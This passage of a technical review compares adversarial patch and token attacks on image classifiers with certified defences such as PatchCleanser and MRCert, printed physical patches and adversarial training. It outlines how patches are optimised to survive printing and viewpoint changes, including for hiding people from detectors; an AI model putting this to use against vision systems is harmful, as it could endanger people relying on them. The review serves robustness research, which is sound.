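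But the theorems in the paper prove only that the masks cover the patch, not that the vote returns the correct label. By the paper's formula, this experiment needs 1,176 masks. Suppose the 6 that cover the patch give the correct label, one more does too, and the other 1,169 all give the same wrong label. The correct label then has 7 votes, and because no label has exactly 6, the method returns the majority label, which is wrong. This might happen without any effort by the attacker, because a mask that covers all but a sliver of the patch could easily restore the correct label. The 75.5% is therefore not a proved lower bound. Lyu and colleagues list 64.9%, from a version of Greedy Cutout, as the strongest earlier result for a transformer at this patch size. That result relies on PatchCleanser's proof, so 64.9% is the better figure to use.

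### Several patches or tokens

PatchCleanser can handle two patches if each mask is replaced by a pair of masks. The classifier then has to be right under every set of four masks. Xiang and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet images with two square patches, each covering 1% of the image. Certified accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single square covering 2%. The number of attacked pixels was about the same, so the drop comes from letting the attacker split them between two places.

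Each of those squares is large enough to contain a token, so 45.8% (with a standard error of about 2 points) is also a lower bound on robust accuracy against two-token attacks. For K tokens, the same approach requires correct answers under every set of 2K masks. With 36 masks, that means 58,905 groups of four for two tokens and about 30 million groups of eight for four tokens.

Voting over columns stops giving guarantees at a smaller budget. One token can affect 16 + 19 − 1 = 34 of the 224 votes, so four tokens spaced far enough apart can affect 136, a majority, and no image can be certified. Three tokens can affect 102 votes, so certification would require the correct label to lead by more than 204.

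Certification is also harder when the attacker can choose the patch's shape. Xiang and colleagues showed that every rectangle covering at most 1% of the image fits inside one of six rectangles, which range from 5 by 224 to 224 by 5 pixels. With masks for all six, certified accuracy on 500 images was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% on the same images when the patch was a 1% square.

### Scattered pixels

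A small mask cannot cover pixels scattered across an image, but interval bounds still work if the first layer's bounds are computed differently. Changing one pixel value shifts a unit in that layer by at most the magnitude of the corresponding weight, so for k changes Chiang and colleagues widen the unit's range by the sum of its k largest weight magnitudes. This overestimates the attack because it assumes the worst set of pixels for each unit separately, while a real attacker must choose one set for the whole network. A convolutional filter also covers so few pixels that a few changes can dominate its output. With 10 changed pixels on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 25.6% for a fully connected network and 13.8% for a convolutional one, even with its filters enlarged from 3 by 3 to 11 by 11.

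Random ablation, another method by Levine and Feizi, extends voting to scattered pixels. It classifies the image many times, each time from a small random sample of pixels, and counts each result as a vote. If each sample contains 50 of 1,000 pixels, the chance that it includes at least one of 10 altered pixels is about 40%. The attacker can therefore change at most about 40% of the votes, and the correct label is safe if it has more than 90% of them. The method estimates these shares by sampling, so its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

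Chiang and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of the two methods.

| Pixels changed | MNIST, intervals | MNIST, random ablation | CIFAR-10, intervals | CIFAR-10, random ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 90.3% | 40.0% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 90.8% | 79.1% | 31.2% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 86.8% | 29.2% | 25.6% | 45.0% |

Random ablation's lead on CIFAR-10 is partly due to its classifier, a ResNet-18 with 78.3% clean accuracy, compared with between 37.0% and 48.4% for the interval method's small network. The budgets for both methods were tiny, since ten pixels cover only about 4% of the area of one token.

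### A patch larger than assumed

PatchCleanser's masks for a 32-pixel patch are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart. A 33-pixel patch can therefore stick out one pixel to the right of one mask and one pixel to the left of the next, so neither mask fully covers it. The proof then fails for every image, although the defence may still work against many actual attacks. Salman and colleagues report that PatchGuard, a 2021 masking defence (unrelated to the anomaly-detection paper of that name), likewise has a certified accuracy of 0% for any patch larger than the size it was built for.

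A defender can prepare for a larger patch than expected, but this lowers certified accuracy against smaller patches. Masks built for a 64 by 64 patch also cover every 32 by 32 patch, but the test is the same for both sizes, so certified accuracy against the smaller patch would be 46.1% instead of the 62.1% achieved with masks built for that size.

Voting defences lose their guarantees more gradually as patches grow. The votes don't depend on the assumed patch size, so a researcher can collect them once and calculate the widest patch that each image's vote margin can withstand. The results show how certified accuracy changes with patch size for the same model. One BagCert network, for instance, had useful certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for every square patch up to 10 by 10 pixels.

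### Detecting an attack instead of correcting it

All the certified accuracies above are for certified recovery, which guarantees the correct label. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes this from certified detection, which guarantees only a warning if an attack would otherwise succeed.

Detection needs one round of masks. The defence classifies the image without a mask and then with each mask, and raises an alarm if any answer differs. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under each mask, a patch that changes the unmasked answer to a wrong label will trigger the alarm, because the classifier still gives the correct label under the mask that covers the patch. The researcher has to check 36 masked images instead of 666.

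This easier test allows higher certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports, a detection defence, with PatchCleanser's masks and certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. CertMask's 75.5%, also from one round of masks, is close to this. But Minority Reports can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. At a setting with about 84% clean accuracy, its certified accuracy was around 60%, much the same as PatchCleanser's. An attacker can also trigger the alarm on purpose, which may be acceptable if a person can take over, but not in a driverless car.

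### Images with several labels

*PatchDEMUX* extends these proofs to classifiers that can assign several labels to one image. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies a single-label defence, in this case PatchCleanser, to each one. Labels that pass the defence's certification test are guaranteed to be correct under any attack within the budget, and the method counts the rest as errors.

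That count is too pessimistic if the attacker has only one patch. Suppose an image contains a dog, a bicycle and people, and none of the three labels passes. If a patch can hide the dog or the bicycle only from the bottom left corner, and the people only from near the top, no single patch can hide all three. *PatchDEMUX* therefore records the positions where each label is vulnerable and uses the largest number of labels vulnerable at any one position.

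On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labels, the undefended transformer had an average precision of 91.1. With the defence, it had an average precision of 85.3 on clean images and a certified value of 44.9 against a 2% patch. Tracking positions contributed 3.1 points of the certified value. Many objects in these scenes are small enough for a mask to cover completely, which probably explains much of the gap between clean and certified precision.

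### Images that arrive already attacked

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images with known labels, so it doesn't tell someone using the classifier whether to trust its answer for a particular new image, which may already contain a patch. One test for a new image checks whether the classifier gives the same answer under every pair of masks as it does without masks. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a clean image passes this test, no successful attack on that image can pass it. Masking the patch restores the original label, which differs from the classifier's answer for the unmasked attacked image.

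MRCert applies up to four masks to an image at once. If the classifier gives the same answer with no mask and with every set of three masks, MRCert certifies that answer. Otherwise, it searches for a single mask with which the answer stays the same when any three masks are added. Such a mask has probably removed a patch, and MRCert certifies the classifier's answer with that mask applied.

A certificate for a new image means that replacing any one region, up to the assumed patch size, would not change the defence's prediction. If the image already contains such a patch, one of those replacements would restore the clean original. The defence must therefore give the same prediction for the original, which the user has never seen.

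Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, on ImageNet. The last row of the table gives the share of clean images for which MRCert is guaranteed to return the correct label with a certificate, for the image and every patched version of it.

| | 16 by 16 patch | 32 by 32 patch |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, certified accuracy | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| MRCert, certified accuracy | 57.8% | 39.5% |
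| MRCert, certified before and after an attack | 38.7% | 15.6% |

The last row requires the classifier to be right under every set of four masks, which is the same condition PatchCleanser's method requires against two patches. So 38.7% is also a lower bound on accuracy against any two-token attack. This is below the 45.8% that Xiang and colleagues found with a different network and a sample of 500 images.

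Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images with real patches. Among the patched images that fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% at 16 pixels and 24.8% at 32 pixels. PatchCURE certified none of these, although it labelled more of the full set of patched images correctly (62.2% against MRCert's 49.0% at 32 pixels). MRCert can still certify a wrong label if it would have mislabelled the clean original, or if the image contains more than one patch or a patch larger than the assumed size.

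## How well do these budgets describe a printed patch?

Researchers often motivate patch attacks by saying that someone could print the patch and stick it on a real object. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual example of stickers that make a classifier classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Most of the attacks described so far edit an image file instead, which is much easier.

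| | K-token attack on a file | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | Exact values, any of 256 levels per channel | Whatever the printer, the light and the camera produce |
| Position | Chosen grid cells, exact to the pixel | Wherever the object falls in the frame |
| Size and shape | Fixed squares | Change with distance and angle |
| Images | One known image at a time | Every photograph of the scene |
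| Model | Full access | Often unknown |

Distance alone can change the budget a lot. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view and software shrinks its picture to 224 by 224 pixels. A sticker 16.5 cm wide that faces the camera from 2 metres away is 16 pixels wide, the width of one token. From half a metre, it is 64 pixels wide and has the area of 16 tokens. From 9 metres, it is less than 4 pixels wide, and each pixel averages an area that filled about 20 pixels at 2 metres, so any fine pattern is lost.

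Printing and photographing a patch also change its colours. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, reports that a patch optimised only on digital images generally stops working once printed. To compensate, the attacker prints a board of reference colours, photographs it and trains a small network to predict how each digital colour will look in the photograph.

The digital budget is still useful as a worst case. Apart from shadows and reflections, a sticker changes only the pixels inside its outline, so a digital attacker who can rewrite that whole region could produce the same picture. Robust accuracy under a large enough digital budget is therefore no higher than accuracy against the sticker, and a certificate that covers any position also covers the sticker if it fits within the certified size. But a successful digital attack is only weak evidence that a printed version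 would work.

### Optimising one patch for many photographs

An attacker who can't control the viewpoint can optimise for many viewpoints at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of random changes, such as rotation, rescaling, brightness and camera noise, and looks for an image $x'$ that works well on average:

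$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants, and a separate penalty keeps the visible change small. At each step, the attack draws a new sample of transformations, computes the gradient through them and updates the image.

Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it a turtle in 2. A baseball meant to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59 of 100 photographs. The attack changed the whole surface of each object, so a small patch budget does not describe it. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image.

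Brown and colleagues applied the idea to patches later in 2017 and also averaged over images and positions, which made the patch universal:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T,\;l\sim L}\big[\log P(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

$A(p,x,l,t)$ is the image $x$ with the patch $p$, transformed by $t$, at position $l$, and $\hat y$ is the target label. The attacker must choose $p$ before knowing the image or the position. In the definition of robust accuracy, the attacker chooses the patch and its position after seeing the image.

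The attack is much harder when one patch has to work across different images and positions, and Brown and colleagues note that such a universal patch has to be significantly larger than a patch for one image at one position. They printed theirs on an ordinary colour printer and advised keeping it within 20 degrees of upright. It had some effect on a phone app whose classifier they hadn't trained against, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

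### Universal patches the size of one token

Gu and colleagues leave out universal patches and black-box attacks because both rarely succeed at the size of a single token. They don't report testing universal patches at that size, but when they pasted patches optimised for one image onto others, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 2.1%. Even with patches covering a quarter of the image, the rate on new images was only 13.4%. A patch trained on many images would probably do better, but it would also have to work when placed imprecisely, and a shift of one pixel disabled their one-token patches.

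Universal patches in published tests are usually much larger. Pintor and colleagues released ten patches, each 50 by 50 pixels, which is 5% of the image and almost the area of ten tokens. They optimised each patch for a particular target label on three convolutional networks together (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). During optimisation, they applied random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and shifts of up to 68 pixels. The table shows the patches' effect on two of those networks and on three others that were not used in the optimisation.

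| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Gave the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (Salman and colleagues) | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |

On the unfamiliar networks, the patches still caused errors but rarely produced the label they were designed for. Pintor and colleagues call the middle column of results robust accuracy, but it averages over random placements, and they describe the evaluation as approximate. Attacks tailored to each image, such as Croce and Hein's, cause far more errors while altering far less of the image.

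### PatchMap and the choice of position

PatchMap, which Kimhi and colleagues published in August 2025, separates a patch's position from its contents. It takes the ten patches from *ImageNet-Patch* and pastes them, without rotation, at every second pixel position in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It tests each patch at widths of 50, 25 and 10 pixels on an ordinary ResNet-50.

That design calls for about 19 billion predictions, but the first release has about 100 million. Excluding positions where the patch would extend past the frame removes less than 40% of positions at any patch size, so the release must cover only a small part of the design.

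Position mattered more than size. The "electric guitar" patch, at 50 pixels wide, fooled ResNet-50 on 32% of correctly classified images when placed at random and on 94% when placed at the best position for each image. At 10 pixels wide, the patch covered less than half the area of a token but still had a successful position on 71% of images, and the "plate" patch had one on 69%.

Those last figures probably depend more on the images than on the patches. With thousands of positions to try, even a plain grey square might hide the one detail a classifier needs, and Kimhi and colleagues report no test with a blank patch. Their method for choosing a position relies on this kind of hiding and needs no access to the classifier. It uses a segmentation network, which labels each pixel by the object it belongs to, and puts the patch where that network gives the highest confidence that there is an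 object.

| Network, 50-pixel "plate" patch | Random position | Best of four preset positions | Guided by segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37% | 35% | 43% |

Someone with a sticker can choose where to put it on an object but can't move it for each photograph. The 46% for guided placement is therefore a better estimate for a sticker attack on ResNet-50 than the 84% for the best position in each image, although both figures come from patches pasted in digitally. An attacker who edits image files can choose the best position every time.

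### Patches combined with noise

Real cameras add noise to the whole picture. In their April 2026 study, Kumar and Agarwal pasted the same ten patches onto images, then added moderate digital noise. Gaussian noise shifts every value by a small random amount, while impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values.

| Network | Clean | Patch only | Patch and Gaussian noise | Patch and impulse noise |
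|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.08% | 29.78% | 3.40% | 1.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.70% | 60.85% | 19.65% | 12.49% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.10% | 82.68% | 68.23% | 62.84% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.74% | 83.71% | 66.99% | 66.09% |

The comparison has no column for noise alone, so it doesn't show how much of the extra damage comes from the noise itself. The attack success rates are more informative because they appear to count only images that received the patch's target label, and noise alone shouldn't make that label more likely than any other. On ResNet-50, the success rate rose from 7.0% with the patch alone to 30.3% with impulse noise added, and on ViT-B/16 it rose from 0.7% to 5.7%. The noise therefore seems to have made the patches more effective, perhaps by hiding evidence for the correct label.

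Kumar and Agarwal also tested object detectors, where the patches alone had little effect. The average precision of one detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from 36.9 to 33.6 with a patch and to 20.9 with a patch and noise. This test has no noise-only result either.

Noise across the whole image falls outside the token and patch budgets. A certificate computed for the clean image therefore doesn't cover the noisy one, though a researcher could certify the noisy image directly.

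### Photographing real patches

Much of the recent physical work concerns detectors. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tried to hide people from person detectors. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, they put a screen showing the patch in front of life-sized cardboard figures. They varied the distance from 2 to 9 metres and the viewing angle by up to 45 degrees sideways and 20 degrees vertically. They also tested a black screen and random noise, which separates the effect of the patch from that of covering part of the body.

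The patches generally weakened with distance, but the results were erratic, with large spikes at some distances. In a separate test with real people, the patches failed in most cases where the person moved or rotated them. Bagley and colleagues also physically tested the patches on detectors they hadn't trained them against, but considered the results too poor to report. Using a screen makes the tests repeatable but leaves printing untested.

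Studies disagree about how much of a patch's effect is lost when it is printed. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches still affected detectors after being printed and photographed. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) measured which colours the ink could produce and compared simulated with physical results. For near-overhead views, the simulated rate was 12.1% and the upper bound on the physical rate was 13.3%, but the physical sample was too small to show whether the two rates differed.

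The closest test for image classifiers is in *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, May 2026). With full access to a vision transformer, Yuan and Zhang optimised a patch for each of seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, to make the network give a chosen wrong label. They then attached the printed patches to the objects and photographed each object about 300 times from different positions.

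They also predicted the result for each camera position in two ways. The simpler method pasted a transformed copy of the patch onto an image of the scene. AdvScene built a 3D model of the scene from photographs, attached the patch to the object's surface in the model and rendered the view. The table gives success rates for selected distances and angles.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
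|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| All photographs | | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Up close and from the side, the printed patch almost never worked, while the pasted copy worked about 60% of the time. Yuan and Zhang explain that the pasted copy still looked as if it faced the camera. But when the camera faced the patch directly, pasting underestimated how often the printed patch worked.

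Most of these errors don't show up in the overall averages. Pasting was off by 6.5 points overall but by almost 60 in one row. AdvScene was off by only 0.7 points overall but overestimated success by 17 points for distant, head-on views. Yuan and Zhang therefore rely on it mainly at short and medium distances.

They also used AdvScene to test, on 59 reconstructed scenes, which random transformations help a patch keep working when the viewpoint changes. Patches optimised without any transformations had almost no effect from other viewpoints. Most of the improvement came from varying perspective, rotation, position and scale, while training with only blur, noise and compression left attack success close to zero in most conditions. They tested both classifiers and detectors on these scenes, but only detectors on a further 28 driving scenes.

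### A sticker, a damaged sensor and a tampered file

The best match for a sticker is a universal patch that covers a stated share of the image, with results averaged over realistic distances, angles and lighting. A K-token attack gives the attacker too much control over colours and position, and scattered tokens would require several stickers. But a one-token budget may be too small, because the sticker takes up more of the image as the camera approaches.

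Fu and colleagues suggest that their one-token attack emulates sensor defects or damage to the optics, because both leave a small noisy region in the image. But the attack optimises the colours in that region to raise the loss, and accidental damage does not. Gu and colleagues found that corrupting four random cells with ordinary noise or blur hardly affected either kind of network. Random corruption at fixed positions is therefore a better model of accidental damage. Deliberate damage, such as a sticker on the lens, is closer to a universal patch because it would affect the same part of every photograph.

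The K-token budget fits best when someone tampers with an image file after the picture is taken. That attacker can set exact pixel values, align them with the grid and design a new change for each image, as long as no later step resizes or compresses the file. But an attacker who can edit the whole file has no obvious reason to stop at one token. The limit makes sense if the attacker controls only part of the picture, such as an advertisement in a screenshot, but then the attacker can't freely choose the position of that part. If the attacker can edit everything but wants to escape notice, a limit on how much each pixel's value may change can be more realistic than a limit on the number of tokens.

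## What do token budgets show that imperceptible pixel-norm attacks do not, and the reverse?

The same two networks can rank in opposite orders under the two kinds of attack. When Fu and colleagues let PGD change every pixel value by at most 0.001, the transformer DeiT-S kept 18.70 points more accuracy than ResNet-50. When they let Patch-Fool rewrite one token, DeiT-S kept 16.31 points less. (Their tables put the networks at 6.25% and 24.00% under the one-token attack, a gap of 17.75 points, so the 16.31 may come from a different run.)

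The table shows accuracy under PGD with 20 steps. Swin-T is a small version of Swin, the transformer that confines attention to windows.

| Largest change to any value | DeiT-S | Swin-T | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.53% | 80.96% | 76.15% |
| 0.001 | 53.70% | 38.80% | 35.00% |
| 0.003 | 11.40% | 2.72% | 1.42% |
| 0.005 | 2.91% | 1.08% | 0.18% |

These budgets are very small. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one colour step in an ordinary image file, so saving the picture would normally erase it. The transformer's lead shrinks quickly, from 18.70 points to 2.73, as the budget approaches a single step. At the usual budget of 8/255, Gu and colleagues fooled both DeiT-small and ResNet-50 on every image.

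Swin's ranking also depends on the attack. Under PGD at 0.001, its robust accuracy is 14.90 points below DeiT-S's, but Gu and colleagues found it about as hard to fool with adversarial tokens as a convolutional network. Attention across the whole image seems to help against tiny changes everywhere but hurt against a large change in one place. However, Fu and colleagues used each network's official weights, so differences in training could explain part of either gap.

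### Limiting how far each pixel can move

A one-token attack changes fewer pixels than a small norm attack but changes them much more. Mild Patch-Fool, the variant that limits the size of the change, helps separate the effects of these two differences. The table gives accuracy when the attacker can change one or four tokens, with a cap on each value.

| Cap on each value | DeiT-S, 1 token | ResNet-50, 1 token | DeiT-S, 4 tokens | ResNet-50, 4 tokens |
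|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% | 28.33% | 15.02% |
| 16/255 | 60.62% | 43.71% | 7.25% | 5.85% |
| 32/255 | 45.83% | 35.18% | 0.64% | 2.44% |
| 64/255 | 30.77% | 29.17% | 0.00% | 1.12% |
| 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% | 0.00% | 0.41% |
| No cap | 6.25% | 24.00% | 0.00% | 1.04% |

With one token, DeiT-S is more robust up to a cap of 64/255 and less robust at 128/255. With two tokens, the networks are already equally robust at 32/255, and with four, the order changes between 16/255 and 32/255. The strength at which transformers become the weaker models therefore depends on the number of tokens attacked. The smaller pair, DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18, also changes order between 64/255 and 128/255 with one token. Their two-token results are less reliable because the figures for DeiT-Ti at 8/255 and 16/255 are identical to those for DeiT-S, which is probably a copying error.

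Removing the 64/255 cap lowers DeiT-S's accuracy under the one-token attack by another 24.5 points, but ResNet-50's by only 5.2. ResNet-50 looks more resistant partly because the search misses perturbations that would fool it, since Croce and Hein's stronger attack left it with 1.2% accuracy.

Fu and colleagues also limited the l2 norm of the whole change, however many tokens it covered. With a limit of 0.5, DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 17.4 points when the change had to stay in one token and by 30.8 points when it could cover four. In the original PGD attack, changing all 150,528 values by 0.001 gives an l2 distance of about 0.39, and DeiT-S led by 18.7 points. So at roughly this size, DeiT-S stays ahead whether the change covers the whole image or one token. Confining the change to one token reverses the order only if the change is also large.

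### Varying the number of pixels in a token

Sparse Patch-Fool limits how many pixels the attacker can change, but not their colours. In the next table, the attacker either has to keep all the changed pixels in one token or can change pixels in any token.

| Pixels changed | DeiT-S, 1 token | ResNet-50, 1 token | DeiT-S, any tokens | ResNet-50, any tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.99% | 57.01% | 68.39% | 49.20% |
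| 50 | 59.74% | 48.96% | 51.44% | 24.16% |
| 150 | 26.84% | 30.69% | 14.02% | 0.76% |
| 200 | 16.63% | 26.52% | 6.77% | 0.36% |
| 250 | 7.89% | 24.00% | 3.57% | 0.16% |

Within one token, DeiT-S falls behind somewhere between 50 and 150 changed pixels, out of 256. If the attacker can scatter the pixels, it stays ahead throughout. The row for 150 pixels shows the effect of density most clearly, since the number of pixels is the same on both sides: scattering them costs DeiT-S 13 points and ResNet-50 30. (The last two columns are loose upper bounds, because this search sometimes did worse when it had more tokens to choose from.)

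Joshi and colleagues found the opposite order when they changed scattered pixels. With 256 pixels changed, their DeiT kept 4.65% accuracy and their ResNet-50 kept 13.95%. Fu and colleagues reduced a ResNet-50 to 0.16% with about the same number of pixels, so Joshi and colleagues' attack probably missed many changes that would have fooled their ResNet. The two ResNet-50s may also have had different weights.

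### Why strength and density might matter

Fu and colleagues conclude that density (how many pixels change within a token) and strength (how far they move) are the two key factors in the ranking. Attention offers a plausible reason. Suppose all 197 tokens start with equal attention scores, and that changing every value in one token by 128/255 raises its score by 10. If the score rises in proportion to the change, the token's share of the attention is:

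| Change to each value | Rise in score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.6 | 0.9% |
| 32/255 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 64/255 | 5 | 43% |
| 128/255 | 10 | 99% |

In this example, a small change barely affects the attention weights, while a large one makes the token dominate them. Changing only a few of the token's pixels would have a similar effect to lowering the cap. A convolutional filter has fixed weights, so nothing comparable happens in a ResNet. The numbers are invented, and real scores depend on the image and the layer, but the example shows how a transformer could withstand weak changes and then fail abruptly as the changes get stronger.

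Other experiments do not reproduce the ranking at low strength. Gu and colleagues also limited the change to each pixel value to 8/255, using networks with matched training, and the transformers still did worse. The table gives fooling rates.

| Width of the attacked square | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels (1 token) | 4.1% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 3.1% |
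| 32 pixels (4 tokens) | 38.7% | 20.9% | 46.8% | 26.0% |
| 112 pixels (49 tokens) | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 99.1% |

The 1.2-point difference between DeiT-small and ResNet-50 with one token may be chance, but the difference of almost 18 points with four tokens probably isn't. With the same cap and one token, Fu and colleagues caused new errors on 16% of the images DeiT-small had classified correctly and 33% of those ResNet-50 had. Both rates are several times higher than Gu and colleagues', and the increase is larger for ResNet-50.

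The choice of position could explain much of this. Fu and colleagues picked a token for each image, whereas Gu and colleagues appear to have averaged over positions, which tends to make a ResNet look more robust. Training could explain the rest. Nobody has run Mild Patch-Fool on the matched pairs, which would show how much each contributes. Until someone does, I would trust the finding that increasing the attack's strength hurts transformers more over the claim that transformers are more robust to weak changes, because the first finding appears within a single set of weights.

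### Many tokens, each changed slightly

Joshi and colleagues tested a mixed-norm attack in 2021 with a stated cap of 1/255, on 300 images.

| Model | Clean | 1 token | 2 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-224 | 88.70% | 68.77% | 50.83% | 15.28% |
| ViT-384 | 90.03% | 53.48% | 28.57% | 4.98% |
| DeiT | 85.71% | 72.42% | 46.84% | 6.31% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.38% | 67.44% | 55.81% | 31.22% |
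| ResNet-101 | 85.71% | 69.10% | 55.14% | 32.89% |
| Wide ResNet | 87.04% | 54.81% | 32.89% | 11.62% |

DeiT is 5 points ahead of ResNet-50 with one token, which is within sampling error, and 25 points behind with five. The cap is the same in every column, so the change in order comes from the number of tokens. The type of architecture doesn't fully determine the ranking, since Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with more channels per layer, does worse than the transformer ViT-224 at all three budgets.

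These accuracies are surprisingly low for such a small cap. Changing five tokens by at most 1/255 per value gives a total l2 distance of at most 0.24, yet DeiT's accuracy was only 6.31%. Fu and colleagues' DeiT-S kept 28.33% accuracy when four tokens could change by eight times as much per value. The real cap may have been larger than 1/255, because the description of the experiment gives it as eight grey levels in one place and one in another, and the attack ran on normalised images, whose values are on a different scale. If so, the comparison between models is still valid, but we can't use the table as evidence about the weakest possible changes.

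### Does adversarial training carry over?

Adversarial training against a norm attack gives some protection against token attacks. Fu and colleagues trained DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18 on images attacked within an l-infinity radius of 4/255, using a fast method that takes one attack step per image.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | 1 token | 2 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, ordinary training | 72.02% | 0.08% | 4.01% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
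| DeiT-Ti, adversarial training | 66.35% | 41.83% | 22.48% | 6.25% | 0.72% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 71.78% | 0.00% | 12.66% | 2.60% | 0.12% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 60.13% | 37.18% | 23.48% | 11.58% | 2.69% |

Training raised DeiT-Ti's accuracy by 42 points against PGD and 18 points against a one-token attack. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 37 and 11 points, respectively. After training, the two networks were almost equally accurate against the one-token attack, but ResNet-18 was still clearly more accurate against a two-token attack.

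Fu and colleagues say that adversarial training helps more against PGD than against Patch-Fool. This holds when we compare trained models with untrained ones, but not when we compare training radii. Increasing the radius from 2/255 to 4/255 raised DeiT-Ti's accuracy by 1.8 points against PGD and by 2.7 points against a one-token attack. A larger radius might therefore be worth trying for token attacks, although it would probably reduce clean accuracy. Croce and Hein's stronger attack left an adversarially trained DeiT-S with 21.4% accuracy and an ordinary one with 0%, so the protection isn't just an artefact of Patch-Fool's weak search.

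Zhong and Liu measured the same kind of transfer for sparse attacks on CIFAR-10, letting the attacker change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Their comparison uses the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all values.

| Training | Accuracy with 20 pixels attacked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% |
| Against l-infinity attacks | 5.3% to 6.7% |
| Against l2 attacks | 4.9% to 14.1% |
| Against l1 attacks | 16.8% to 16.9% |
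| Against an older sparse attack | 2.4% to 4.5% |
| Against Zhong and Liu's sparse attack | 36.2% to 61.7% |

Training against attacks with the same kind of budget as the test raised robust accuracy by far the most, but only when the training attack was strong. Networks trained on the older sparse attack did worse than networks trained against l-infinity attacks, even though the sparse attack used the same kind of budget as the test. They kept up to 61.1% accuracy under the attack used in training, so they had learned to resist that attack's search method rather than attacks within that budget in general.

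### Robustness to several budgets at once

A defender who faces both norm and token attacks needs a network that withstands both. Union accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in a set. For the adversarially trained DeiT-Ti above, accuracy averages 32% across PGD at 2/255 and the one-token attack, but union accuracy can't exceed 22.48%.

Average and worst-case robustness can differ widely even without token attacks. In *Auto-ART*, a robustness-testing framework, Talluri (2026) reports a difference of 23.5 points between the two on leading CIFAR-10 models. Talluri also cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark of 16 models under nine attacks at 20 strengths each, where worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. That result depends on how strong the strongest attacks were, so it doesn't mean that models would do as badly under every combination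 of modest budgets.

Adding a new attack to the training can undo earlier protection. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied networks that first learn to resist one attack and then train briefly on others as they appear. They prove a bound on the difference between a network's average losses under two attacks:

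$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\;\le\; M\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\Delta_1(x_i)+\Delta_2(x_i)\big)+D$$

Here $\Delta_1(x_i)$ and $\Delta_2(x_i)$ are the largest l2 distances that the two attacks can move the network's label scores for image $x_i$. $M$ is an upper limit on how fast the loss changes with the scores, and $D$ accounts for having only $n$ sample images. The bound holds with a chosen high probability and assumes that the loss is bounded. If neither attack can move the scores far, the network can't do much worse under one than under the other.

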